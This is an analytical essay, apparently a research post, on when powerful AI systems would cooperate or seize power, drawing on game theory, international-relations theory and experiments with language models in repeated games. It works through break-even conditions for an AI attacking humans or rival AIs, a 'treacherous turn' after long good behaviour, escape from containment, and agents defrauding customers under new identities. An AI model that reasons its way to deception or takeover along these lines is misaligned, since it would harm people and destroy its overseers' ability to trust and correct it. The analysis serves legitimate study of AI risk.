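This is a good argument against an early attack by an AI that depends on Earth's factories. The AI's incentives are less clear once the base can support itself. Suppose that on Earth the AI values cooperation at 0.5, success at 1 and failure at 0, so it attacks if its chance of winning is above 50%. A base on Mars might raise the value of cooperation to 0.8, which would raise the break-even chance to 80%. But the base might also survive a failed attack on Earth. If failure is therefore worth 0.7, the break-even chance drops to about 33%, and the AI has more reason to attack than it had without the base.

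Potapov presents the argument as qualitative, and doesn't claim that a way off Earth would make an AI benevolent or stop it from seeking power. He also points out that humans may be unable to promise lasting cooperation, and that the AI may be unable to prove that it won't exploit a chance to take over. Space removes the reason to fight only while there is enough within reach for everyone. If there are several AIs, they might want the same sites on Mars, and the first to arrive could exclude the rest.

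### When the balance changes

In all these cases, the AI cooperates because it expects to get more of what it wants that way. Bostrom warns against relying on this. He imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. People might arrange things so that it can calculate the most decimals by promoting human welfare. But if it later expects to calculate more by destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". This could happen without any change in the AI's goals, so a long record of good behaviour would not rule it out.

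For cooperation to remain the better choice, an AI's chance of winning must stay below (C − F)/(S − F) as its abilities and the world's wealth grow. Its partners therefore have to keep producing things that it values and could not get by seizing their property, and no AI or group of AIs must gain a lead that makes it likely to win with few losses. An AI that fails must also still lose a lot, which is harder to ensure once it has a secure base elsewhere.

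Deals between AIs need an enforcer that could survive a betrayal by any of the parties. Two evenly matched AIs have no one else to enforce a deal if one of them cheats. In a larger group, the others could punish a cheater if they were willing to and it hadn't already become stronger than all of them combined. The AIs would also have to expect these conditions to last, since an AI that expects to lose its position may attack while it still can.

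An AI that valued cooperation for its own sake would have a reason to keep its promises even after it became strong enough to break them. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. Without that verification, its partners couldn't tell it apart from an AI that would keep its promises only until it could gain by breaking them.

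## Does fear of rivals make an AI seek power sooner?

An AI that can't be sure its partners will keep their promises may have a reason to weaken them before they can weaken it, even if all of them would prefer to be left alone. Political scientists have studied when such fears lead states to fight. Much of their reasoning assumes only that agents have goals and some power, and that nobody above them can enforce agreements, so it may apply to AIs too. It suggests that fear makes some AIs seek power sooner, especially those that expect rivals to overtake them, but gives others a reason to hold back.

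### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that many steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. But Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain in turn saw it as a threat.

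The chess robots could end up in the same position. If robot A doubles its computing power to guard against intrusion, it also becomes better at breaking into robot B, so B has a reason to double its own.

The dilemma is worse for agents that one betrayal could destroy. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait to see what others did, while Austria had strong neighbours and claimed a right to interfere in their affairs. An AI with copies in many places would be more like Britain, and one in a single data centre more like Austria. Jervis warns, however, that an agent that is safe because it is stronger than everyone else can also exploit them.

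He describes four possible worlds, which depend on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Doubly dangerous: even agents that want only safety may strike first | The dilemma remains, but agents can often all be fairly safe |
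| Preparations look different | No dilemma, but attack is possible and may be tempting | Doubly stable |

In a conflict fought by hacking, preparing to attack could look much like preparing to defend, because an AI that can find flaws in software can either repair them or exploit them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but that defenders may gain it as investment grows. Suppose a program has ten flaws. If the attacker and the defender each find one at random, the attack succeeds nine times in ten. The odds are the same if each finds nine, because the attacker has probably found the one the defender missed. If both find all ten, the attack never succeeds.

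### A deal that would not last

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why states fight when some deal would leave both sides better off than a destructive war, as is the case with the five equally strong AIs. One reason is that neither side can credibly commit to keeping the deal.

He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate.

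The same problem arises whenever striking first is a large enough advantage. Suppose whichever AI attacks first has a 70% chance of winning everything, and each side's losses in a war are worth a tenth of what they are fighting over. Each can then expect a surprise attack to gain it 60% of the total, so each needs at least 60% to keep the peace, and no split gives both that much. Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks that first-strike advantages more often make other disputes harder to settle.

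He thinks preventive war, in which a declining power attacks before its rival grows stronger, is more common. The following example adapts his model from *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006). Two AIs share resources worth 1 a year. Each values a year's resources at 95% of the previous year's, so the whole future is worth 20. AI B is ahead and would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30% chance from next year on. A war permanently destroys a fifth of the resources, and the winner gets the rest.

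| | Value to B | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks now | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| B gets 60% and A gets 40% every year | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| The best B can expect if it waits | 9.4 | 10.6 |

Both AIs prefer the 60–40 division to war. But from next year, A could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year from fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.40. B could then keep at most 0.44 a year. Even if B takes everything this year, waiting is worth about 9.4 to B (1 + 0.95 × 0.44 × 20). B therefore does better by attacking now.

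A cannot commit to a division that it will later be strong enough to reject. As Fearon stresses, the declining side, here B, fears the peace it will have to accept later. B can have this fear without misjudging A or expecting A to attack, and even if A is no greedier than B.

Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power are what cause the trouble. If both sides are very patient, the declining side attacks when

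Δ × (1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. Here 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2. If the same shift took ten years, B could take everything while it was losing its lead and would expect about 13.3 from waiting, so it would not attack.

A could also prevent the war by limiting its own growth. If B's chance of winning fell only to 50%, B could get up to 12.4 by waiting, which would leave A with at least 7.6 instead of the 4.8 it would get from a war. Fear of a rival therefore gives B a reason to seize power sooner, but it gives A a reason to improve itself less, provided B can verify that A has stopped.

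Fear of rivals could also lead states to war before any AI seeks power for itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.

### How much security is enough?

Theorists of international relations disagree about how much power a state needs to feel safe. John Mearsheimer argues that states can't be certain what others intend or how much power they will need later, so the safest course is to become dominant when they can. Kenneth Waltz argues that states mainly want to keep their position, and that pursuing as much power as possible is usually too risky.

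In *Mearsheimer's World*, Snyder (2002) finds it puzzling that Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree, because Waltz would accept nearly all of Mearsheimer's stated assumptions. He concludes that Mearsheimer also assumes, without saying so, that states value security very highly. Waltz's states stop acquiring power once they are reasonably safe, while Mearsheimer's continue to acquire it, though only when the benefits outweigh the risks and costs. Snyder also points out that if every state is looking for chances to expand, little of the security "dilemma" remains, because their fears of one another are justified.

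For an AI, survival is usually an instrumental goal, so how much security it wants depends on its final goal. Suppose a chess robot can play 100 games a year and has a 40% chance of being destroyed before it starts. Each tenth of its resources it puts into defence halves the risk but means ten fewer games. With no defence it expects to play 60 games. With one or two tenths it expects 72, and with three it expects only 66.5. A robot that wants to play as many games as possible would therefore put no more than two tenths into defence, as Waltz would predict.

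A robot that wants only ten games a year can spend nine tenths of its resources on defence, which cuts the risk to below 0.1%. An easily satisfied AI has less reason to start a war it might lose, but it may also build far more defences than an ambitious one. If others can't tell those defences from weapons, its modest goal will not reassure them.

Mearsheimer considers domination of the whole world virtually impossible for a state, unless it gains clear nuclear superiority. If a decisive strategic advantage is within an AI's reach, his advice to seek dominance now is more relevant to that AI than to most states. Waltz's advice is more relevant to an AI that can make itself safe without defeating everyone else. The presence of rivals is therefore not enough to tell us which of them an AI would resemble. (Evidence from language models in simulated crises comes later.)

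### Conflict between AIs and humans

*War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (Totschnig 2023) overstates how much writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI would attack humans because it saw them as a threat to its existence. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, kills the roboticist for this reason. But most of those writers did not ask why humans and an AI would fail to make a deal.

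The philosopher Simon Goldstein takes up this question in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He considers AIs with conflicting goals and roughly human-level power, and discusses three main causes of war.

Disagreement about who would win can prevent a peaceful settlement. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the resources. If both sides think they have a 60% chance of winning, each expects fighting to yield 48% of the original resources, so they can find a division that both prefer to war. If both think they have a 70% chance, each expects 56%, and no division can satisfy both. Goldstein expects large disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure, no such war has happened before, and people may assume that AIs will always be docile.

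Announcing one's strength may not help. Fearon describes how Japan, before its 1904 war with Russia, knew much more about its chances than the Russians did but could not convince them without revealing how it planned to win. Similarly, if an AI proved it could break into a rival's computers by revealing the flaws it had found, the rival could then repair them.

The second cause is a shift in power. Goldstein gives three reasons AIs might gain strength quickly: developers can train them with more data and computing power, new abilities may appear suddenly, and AIs may improve themselves. The bargain itself can also shift power, since an AI becomes stronger if humans agree to let it improve itself and weaker if it agrees to an off switch.

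Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it shifts power. This seems too pessimistic. Powell describes a result of Fearon's that two sides never fight over such concessions if each one changes the odds of winning only slightly. In Powell's version, when war destroys a fifth of the resources, war is certain only if those odds suddenly jump by at least 25 percentage points. Small, verified improvements might therefore allow peace, although humans would have to make one concession after another. An off switch would be harder to divide into small steps.

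The third cause concerns how far a war would spread. Human enemies often limit their wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. These limits work partly because each side has something similar to lose, but AIs may have no civilians or cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

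His proposals include measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, and including them in democratic institutions. A territory would give AIs a border to defend and something to lose, but, as in the Mars base example, it could also help them survive a failed attack.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

In the two-AI case above, both AIs were already strong enough to fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first powerful AI would let a second one get that far. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model is the source of the earlier rule that a single AI ends up in control if attack time (A) is less than lag time (L) plus defence time (D). The model also includes takeoff time (T), which runs from when an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan an attack or a defence. The leader can attack at time T + A, and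 the follower has its defence ready at L + T + D, so a single AI wins outright if

T + A < L + T + D.

Takeoff time delays both AIs equally, so it cancels out, leaving A < L + D. A slow takeoff would therefore make several powerful AIs more likely only if it also changed one of the other times.

Bostrom argues that the speed of takeoff matters. He imagines two projects six months apart, whose AIs begin improving much faster after nine months and become strong superintelligences three months later. The leader then becomes a superintelligence three months before the follower begins to speed up. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, this lead makes no difference because a finished defence stops any attack, however capable the attacker. They accept that takeoff speed would matter if the outcome depended on the AIs' relative abilities. Relative ability seems likely to matter for most defences,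 except perhaps a perfectly secure computer system.

Their first example is for someone who expects the lag to last months, an attack to take days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack:

| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Does one AI win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
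| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

One AI is certain to win if either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack. The probabilities of these cases add up to 0.92, so the chance of a single winner is at least that high. In the other two cases, the outcome depends on whether the lag and the defence together take longer than the attack.

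In another example, the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack 30 and a defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The lag and the defence together average 18, 12 less than the attack. If the three times vary independently and follow normal distributions, the chance of a single winner is only about 0.3%. It rises to 50% if the average lag is 27. The model is therefore more useful for showing which times matter than for predicting the number of winners.

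A few months is a reasonable guess at the gap between the leading developers in late 2026, though companies can keep their strongest AIs private. The lag in the model, however, is the gap between AIs that can act on goals of their own, which may be different. Suppose one developer is three months ahead but keeps its AI contained for five months of testing, while its competitor releases an equally capable AI immediately. The competitor's AI is then free to act two months earlier. An accidental escape could have the same effect, and there might be no lag between two copies of one stolen AI.

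A small gap between developers could still be decisive for their AIs. If an attack takes a week, a one-month lead is more than enough, provided the leader chooses to attack.

### Would the first AI attack as soon as it could?

The simple model assumes that an AI would seek power sooner if it feared rivals, because any other powerful AI might later get in its way. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax this assumption by letting each AI compare the expected values of attacking and holding back. This gives the same break-even formula as Shulman's argument. They think a leader would value victory far more than holding back, partly because the follower might later overtake it and attack. If so, the leader is in the same position as AI B.

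The leader's decision to attack depends heavily on what happens if the attack fails. Suppose the leader values victory at 1 and holding back at 0.5. If a failed attack is worth 0.4, the leader attacks when its chance of winning is above 17%. If a failed attack is worth nothing, the chance must be above 50%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They mention sanctions and retaliation, but treat a failed attack as roughly as good for the attacker as a successful defence. That is optimistic for the attacker if the victim survives and has allies.

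The leading AI also may not know that it is ahead. An AI that is unsure whether it is six months ahead or six months behind has less reason to expect its attack to work, and more reason to prepare for someone else's. Having more rivals has a similar effect, because an attacker has to defeat all of them. An AI with a 90% chance of defeating each of five rivals has only a 59% chance of defeating them all, if the outcomes are independent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect uncertainty and a large number of rivals to make AIs defend themselves instead of attacking.

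In the model, defences threaten nobody, which corresponds to the bottom row of Jervis's table, where defensive and offensive postures can be told apart. In the top row, where they can't, an AI that responded to uncertainty by building defences could frighten the others into attacking.

They also propose making AIs less certain of one another's abilities, while Goldstein's paper on war recommends measuring those abilities better. The advice differs because the war paper assumes the two sides can bargain, which is easier when they agree about who would win. The simple model has no bargaining, so an AI that learns it is far ahead learns only that it can attack safely. Which advice is better therefore depends on whether AIs can make credible commitments.

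Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that the leader and the follower can secure peace through a deal. If the follower gives the leader something in return for peace, the leader can take it and attack anyway, perhaps with a better chance of winning than before. They accept that a leader with a lot to gain from trade might keep its word.

### Claiming resources first

Fear of rivals can also lead an AI to claim resources sooner, even if it never attacks anyone. Omohundro points out that claiming resources early keeps them from others and gives an agent longer to use them. He expects AIs to explore for these reasons, and to try to be first in every new region.

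Suppose a mine is worth 10 to an AI, and claiming it would use up resources worth 8 this year but only 3 next year, when better machines are available. An AI without rivals gains 2 by claiming the mine now and 7 by waiting, so it waits. If a rival is more than about 71% likely to take the mine in the meantime, waiting gains the AI less than 2 on average, so it does better to claim the mine now. The risk of losing the mine makes the AI expand sooner, for a gain of 2 instead of 7. If several AIs reason this way, they may all hurry to claim things that none of them needs yet.

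Once others hold resources, taking them may require a fight, and the weaker side can try to make that fight unattractive. *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009), the abstract for a talk, imagines AIs that can redesign their own physical structure. An AI in conflict with others would make its structure and behaviour so complex that they would have to waste resources sensing and modelling it. Omohundro calls the result "Mutually Assured Distraction". It uses up resources on all sides, which gives every side a reason to agree to live in peace.

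He thinks some weaker AIs could survive alongside stronger ones in this way, because setting a hard problem can be much easier than solving it. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but recovering them from the product is much harder with known methods on ordinary computers. He assumes that P does not equal NP, or roughly that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

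That assumption guarantees only that some instances of a problem are hard, but a weak AI would need a reliable supply of hard ones. Complexity also offers little protection against an attacker that wants to destroy the AI, since it can do that without understanding how the AI works. Complexity works better against an attacker that wants to take over the AI's machines intact. But an AI that hides how it works also hides how strong it is, and a rival that underestimates it may decide to attack.

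## Do reputation and repeated dealing restrain AI agents?

An AI that could profit by cheating a partner may hold back if it will need that partner again, or if others will hear about it. Game theorists have worked out how much the agent must care about the future for this to work, assuming that somebody can still punish it after the betrayal.

### The threat of retaliation

In the chess robots' original game, a robot that attacks alone gets 5 (T, for temptation) and its victim gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3 (R, for reward), and if both attack, each gets 1 (P, for punishment).

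Now suppose they play every day, with no fixed last day. Each robot follows a strategy called grim trigger, in which it holds back until the other attacks and then attacks every day from then on. Payoffs are multiplied by a discount factor δ for each day of delay, to account for both impatience and the chance that the game ends. For example, if a robot values a payoff tomorrow at 95% of the same payoff today, and the game has a 10% chance of ending tonight, δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

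A robot that always holds back gets

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A robot that attacks today gets T once and P on every later day:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which is the same as

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, holding back is worth at least as much as attacking only if δ is at least 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.6, holding back is worth 7.5 and attacking is worth 6.5. If δ is 0.4, holding back is worth 5 and attacking is worth about 5.7.

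A high enough δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because attacking every day is still a Nash equilibrium. Cooperation also breaks down if the robots know which day is the last. Neither has a reason to hold back on that day, so neither has anything to lose by attacking the day before, and so on back to the first day.

Under grim trigger, a single accident ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, so a robot that has attacked once can restore peace by accepting one attack in return. Over those two days the attacker gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. This milder punishment deters an attack only if δ is at least two thirds.

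### A betrayal that ends the game

These calculations assume that the victim will still be able to retaliate tomorrow, which Fearon's dead gunslinger could not. Suppose a lone attack has a chance q of disabling the other robot for good, after which the attacker gets 5 every day. If the victim survives, it retaliates as before. Holding back is then the better choice only if

δ × (1 − q) ≥ 0.5.

| Chance that an attack disables the victim | Smallest δ at which holding back is worthwhile |
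|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% or more | none below 1 |

If total control is worth more than 5 a day, even a small chance of winning can be enough to make a robot attack. For a robot that cares about the future almost as much as the present, cooperation holds only if q, the chance of winning, is below (3 − 1)/(V − 1), where V is the daily value of control. The limit is 50% when V is 5 and 10% when V is 21. This is the same as Shulman's break-even chance when a failed attack leads to endless retaliation. Patience usually favours cooperation because punishment comes later, but it also makes permanent control more attractive because those benefits come later too.

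If the four surviving robots see the attack, they could refuse to trade with the attacker or could attack it together. The next section discusses whether they would. Among equals, a reputation for keeping promises would therefore help with almost any final goal that benefits from trade, loans or being left alone. Such a reputation is a plausible convergent instrumental goal, although neither Omohundro's list nor Bostrom's includes it.

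A good reputation becomes less valuable to an agent as it nears dominance, because it can take what it previously needed others to give willingly. Until then, the agent has good reason to behave well, so its good behavior is weak evidence of how it will act later, as in Bostrom's pi example.

### Reputation among strangers

Retaliation by the victim works only if the same two agents are likely to meet again. In a large population they may not be, but agents can still cooperate by helping those who have helped others, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. In the standard model, which *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* describes, a donor can give up a payoff of c so that a recipient gains a larger payoff, b.

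Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, study a version in which agents alternate between giving and receiving and never meet the same partner twice. If everyone can see everything that has happened, and the game has no known end, cooperation can be an equilibrium when

δ ≥ c/b.

A donor gives up c now to keep a good reputation, which earns it b in the next round. This is worthwhile only if δ, the weight the donor gives to the next round's payoff, is at least c/b. For example, if the donor gives up 1 to provide a benefit of 4, δ must be at least 0.25. If only the donor and the recipient know what happened, the donor gains nothing by helping, so self-interested agents never give. Recipients' public reports can replace direct observation, provided they are honest and others act on them.

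If reputation is a simple count of good and bad deeds, an agent that refuses to help a known cheat looks like a cheat itself. Under more complex norms, the judgement also depends on the recipient's reputation. The biologists Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight such norms that can maintain cooperation, but *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that they assumed everyone shares one public judgement of each agent.

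When agents judge privately and sometimes make mistakes, disagreements can spread. Suppose agent C wrongly believes that B is a cheat. When A helps B, C thinks worse of A and refuses to help it, and agents that respect A then think worse of C. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies which norms remain stable despite errors, but for public judgements rather than private ones.

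Reputation among strangers requires lasting identities, conduct that somebody can observe, and a shared record that others can interpret in the same way. People meet the first requirement fairly easily, since they can't copy themselves and find it hard to take on a new identity.

### Copies, new names and retraining

Copying an AI agent makes it unclear who owns its reputation. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) treats each copy as a new agent with its own ID. This protects a copy from blame for what other copies do, but if they all run the same software, misconduct by one is evidence about the rest. If the copies share one name instead, each can borrow against the same reputation. When lenders trust that name with a loan of 100, a thousand copies could borrow a total of 100,000 before anyone hears about the first default. The copies can also praise one another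 in the shared record, and there are more agents to monitor.

An agent can abandon a bad record by changing its name, even if others saw everything it did. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that can either work honestly for a fee or steal what customers have entrusted to it and start again. A better score and a longer record both bring the agent more business, so a good reputation gives it more to lose by stealing but also more to steal.

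Suppose an agent earns 20 a month in fees and could instead steal 500. If it values each month at 99% of the one before, its future honest fees are worth 2,000. Stealing is more profitable if the agent can return to full business under a new name within 28 months. If stealing also meant losing a deposit of 100, the agent would have to return within 22 months. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest work less profitable, because they tie up money. A fixed charge for registering a new name would mostly deter small agents, because it doesn't rise with the amount an agent could steal.

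Customers could also distrust every newcomer, but that would hurt honest ones. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) suggests that a short-lived agent could prove that it came from a trusted parent and rely on the parent's reputation. The parent's reputation would then suffer if the agent misbehaved, which matters only if the parent can't easily change its own name. Courts could also give owners a reason to prevent misbehavior by holding them responsible for their agents, but *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous AI agents.

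Retraining can change an AI agent's behaviour without changing its name or record, so a partner who has not observed the agent since may be trusting a record that no longer predicts what it will do. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) notes that an agent can outlive a model version or the computer it runs on, and proposes testing whether its commitments and behaviour survive authorised changes.

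Retraining can also weaken the threat of punishment. If an AI expects a successor with different goals to take over its name, it has little reason to protect the reputation attached to that name. Copying can have a similar effect, because an AI whose copies all share one final goal may not mind if others punish one of them, as long as the rest can keep pursuing that goal.

### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

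In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, researchers can vary the chance of another round and see whether language models respond. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments with the same payoffs as the chess robots' game. Most began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and two copies each of a Google model and an OpenAI model. Each player faced every other player in each of five phases, and strategies with above-average scores could gain copies for the next phase.

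The models knew the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round. With these payoffs, grim trigger can support cooperation only if that chance is at most 50%. The cooperation rates of the two newer models were as follows:

| Chance that the match ends after a round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
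| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini stopped cooperating when cooperation was no longer an equilibrium, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and was eliminated by the third phase. Gemini ended that tournament with 16 of the 24 places. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and both models are now old, but the difference is too large to be explained by luck.

A final tournament included three language models, with a 10% chance of ending after each round. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 63% of the time after its opponent had exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. All three still cooperated in more than 92% of rounds, because they rarely defected first.

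### Turning reputation and gossip on and off

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of supporting cooperation in the same four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They told six models to maximise their own points. In the repeated games, each match had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, and players could see the last three rounds. The scores below are averages, where 0 means that everyone defected and 1 means that everyone cooperated:

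| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single game | 0.07 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partners, with each partner's own record | 0.32 |
| New partners, with records of their past partners too | 0.23 |
| A mediator that can play on the players' behalf | 0.70 |
| Contracts that make players pay one another | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium with repetition, fuller reputation records, mediators or contracts, so the theory doesn't predict the large differences in how well these mechanisms worked. Mediators and contracts worked best, but the simulation enforced them automatically, so the agents didn't have to find an enforcer.

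The models made poor use of reputation. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Extra information about past partners seemed to confuse them, although in theory it helps distinguish cheating from justified punishment.

Zhu and colleagues had better results when they let agents gossip. Agents played the donation game with a discount factor of 0.99 and no known end, and never met the same partner twice. Without gossip, six of the eight models never donated. When recipients could broadcast a comment about each donor to everyone, donation rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode.

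The comments had five levels of tone, from praise to harsh criticism. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed in advance what the numbers meant. This suggests that gossip helped partly because agents learned from it how to interpret each other's behaviour, which they don't learn from a bare history. But the two studies used different games, models and discount factors, so gossip may not be the only reason for the difference.

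Gossip also worked fairly well against dishonest agents. The others gave less and less to an agent that never donated. In another test, two agents always refused to give, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most of the models, honest agents still did better than this pair because they compared the gossip with their own experience. However, no agent could change its name to escape a bad reputation, which may be a cheat's easiest defence.

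### Paying to punish

An agent that punishes another gives something up to do so, so each agent would rather leave punishment to others. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would spend tokens to punish each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy received 20 tokens per round. They first chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. They then decided how much to put into their group's pool, which grew by 60% before the members divided it equally. Members of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens, and could spend each one to give another agent one token or take three away.

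If all seven agents join the same group, one that contributes nothing ends up with about 15 more tokens than if it had contributed everything. The other six could remove 18 of its tokens by spending one each, which would make free-riding unprofitable. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design used 1.66 punishments for every reward, but the language models used between 0 and 0.88.

Some models cooperated anyway. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens a round, about the same as the human average of 18.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, contributed an average of 5.4 tokens and free-rode (contributed five tokens or fewer) 69% of the time. It earned an average of 39.8 tokens a round, about what agents get when nobody contributes, while GPT-4o earned 48.1.

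Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models less cooperative. But when Tewolde and colleagues later tested games played only once, recent models without extended reasoning also defected almost every time. Piedrahita and colleagues reshuffled the agents' identifiers every round, so no agent could build a reputation or track repeat offenders. The free-riding they observed therefore doesn't show that a model would ignore its reputation if it had one.

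### Managing a shared resource

An agent can also ruin cooperation by misjudging what will happen. In GovSim (Piatti and colleagues, 2024), five agents running the same model share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. In each of 12 simulated months, they harvest and then discuss the results (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025). If they take too much, the resource runs out.

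Only a small fraction of the original models kept the resource from running out. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures occurred because the models could not reason about the long-term effects of harvesting. Agents in a related 2025 study managed a shared resource better when they explicitly considered future consequences. Better foresight can therefore help, but only if the agents also have a reason to leave some of the resource for one another.

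Newer models still vary widely in how long their groups last. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a later study based on GovSim, found that in one condition groups running Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted an average of 10.8 rounds and groups running Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted 2.8. Groups running Claude Haiku 4.5 lasted 7.8 rounds in that condition and 3.6 under a dictator, though these averages are quite uncertain.

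### Strategy or imitation?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma and human behavior, so a model could cooperate without taking its future payoffs into account. Payne and Alloui-Cros tried to check whether models considered those payoffs by asking them for a reason with every move. Two language models then classified a tenth of the nearly 32,000 reasons collected. Where the two classifiers agreed, about 95% of the Google models' reasons and about 76% of the OpenAI models' reasons mentioned how long the match might last.

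They think these reasons shaped the moves, and their most interesting evidence is a mistake Gemini made in the tournament where each match had a 75% chance of ending after each round. Gemini once calculated that a match would last four rounds on average, when the true figure is 1.33, and it cooperated. This suggests that the calculation mattered. But Gemini's explanation also cited tit-for-tat's strong record in such games, so even here it is hard to separate reasoning from memory. A stronger test would be to edit a model's reasons and see whether its move changed.

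Experiments that change the incentives are more informative, and their results are mixed. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, cite earlier studies in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 barely responded to the chance of another round. Tewolde and colleagues also found no response in repeated games with the same partner, but they varied the chance only between 70% and 90%. The threshold for sustaining cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma is 50%, so a strategic player could reasonably have cooperated every time. Under the reputation systems, their models cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, which is harder to explain.

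Researchers also have to tell the models the relevant facts. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found cooperation rates of 89% to 95% in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its first version treated this as a departure from rational play in a game with a known end, but a correction notes that the models had not been told when the game would end, so cooperation could have been rational.

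Comparisons with people give little support to the idea that language models simply imitate human choices. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five small open models over 100 rounds. When players knew that their partners would change, people cooperated 28.5% of the time and several models more than 80%. Those models also didn't follow their incentives very well, and may have learned a general habit of being agreeable.

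GPT-5.2 looks more strategic. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round. Their payoffs require a δ of only 0.35. The model began by cooperating in at least nine out of ten matches, rarely attacked first, and punished attacks for longer than people did. The same model almost always defected in the single games that Tewolde and colleagues ran. This is what a self-interested player would do, although the two studies gave it different instructions. (Talking also helped: people cooperated with it in 49% of rounds without a conversation and 84% after one before the match.)

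The clearest evidence of strategic cooperation comes from Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models. The models gave nothing when gossip was off, gave often when it was on, and generally gave less when future payoffs counted for less. Explaining the game's equilibria helped some weaker models, but it was not the main reason for cooperation.

No agent in these repeated games could disable its partners and take control. The closest condition to this was a donation game with a known last round, after which an agent's reputation would no longer matter. In that game, the reasoning models mostly refused to donate from the first round, even with gossip.

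## Would AIs form alliances, and would humans be inside them?

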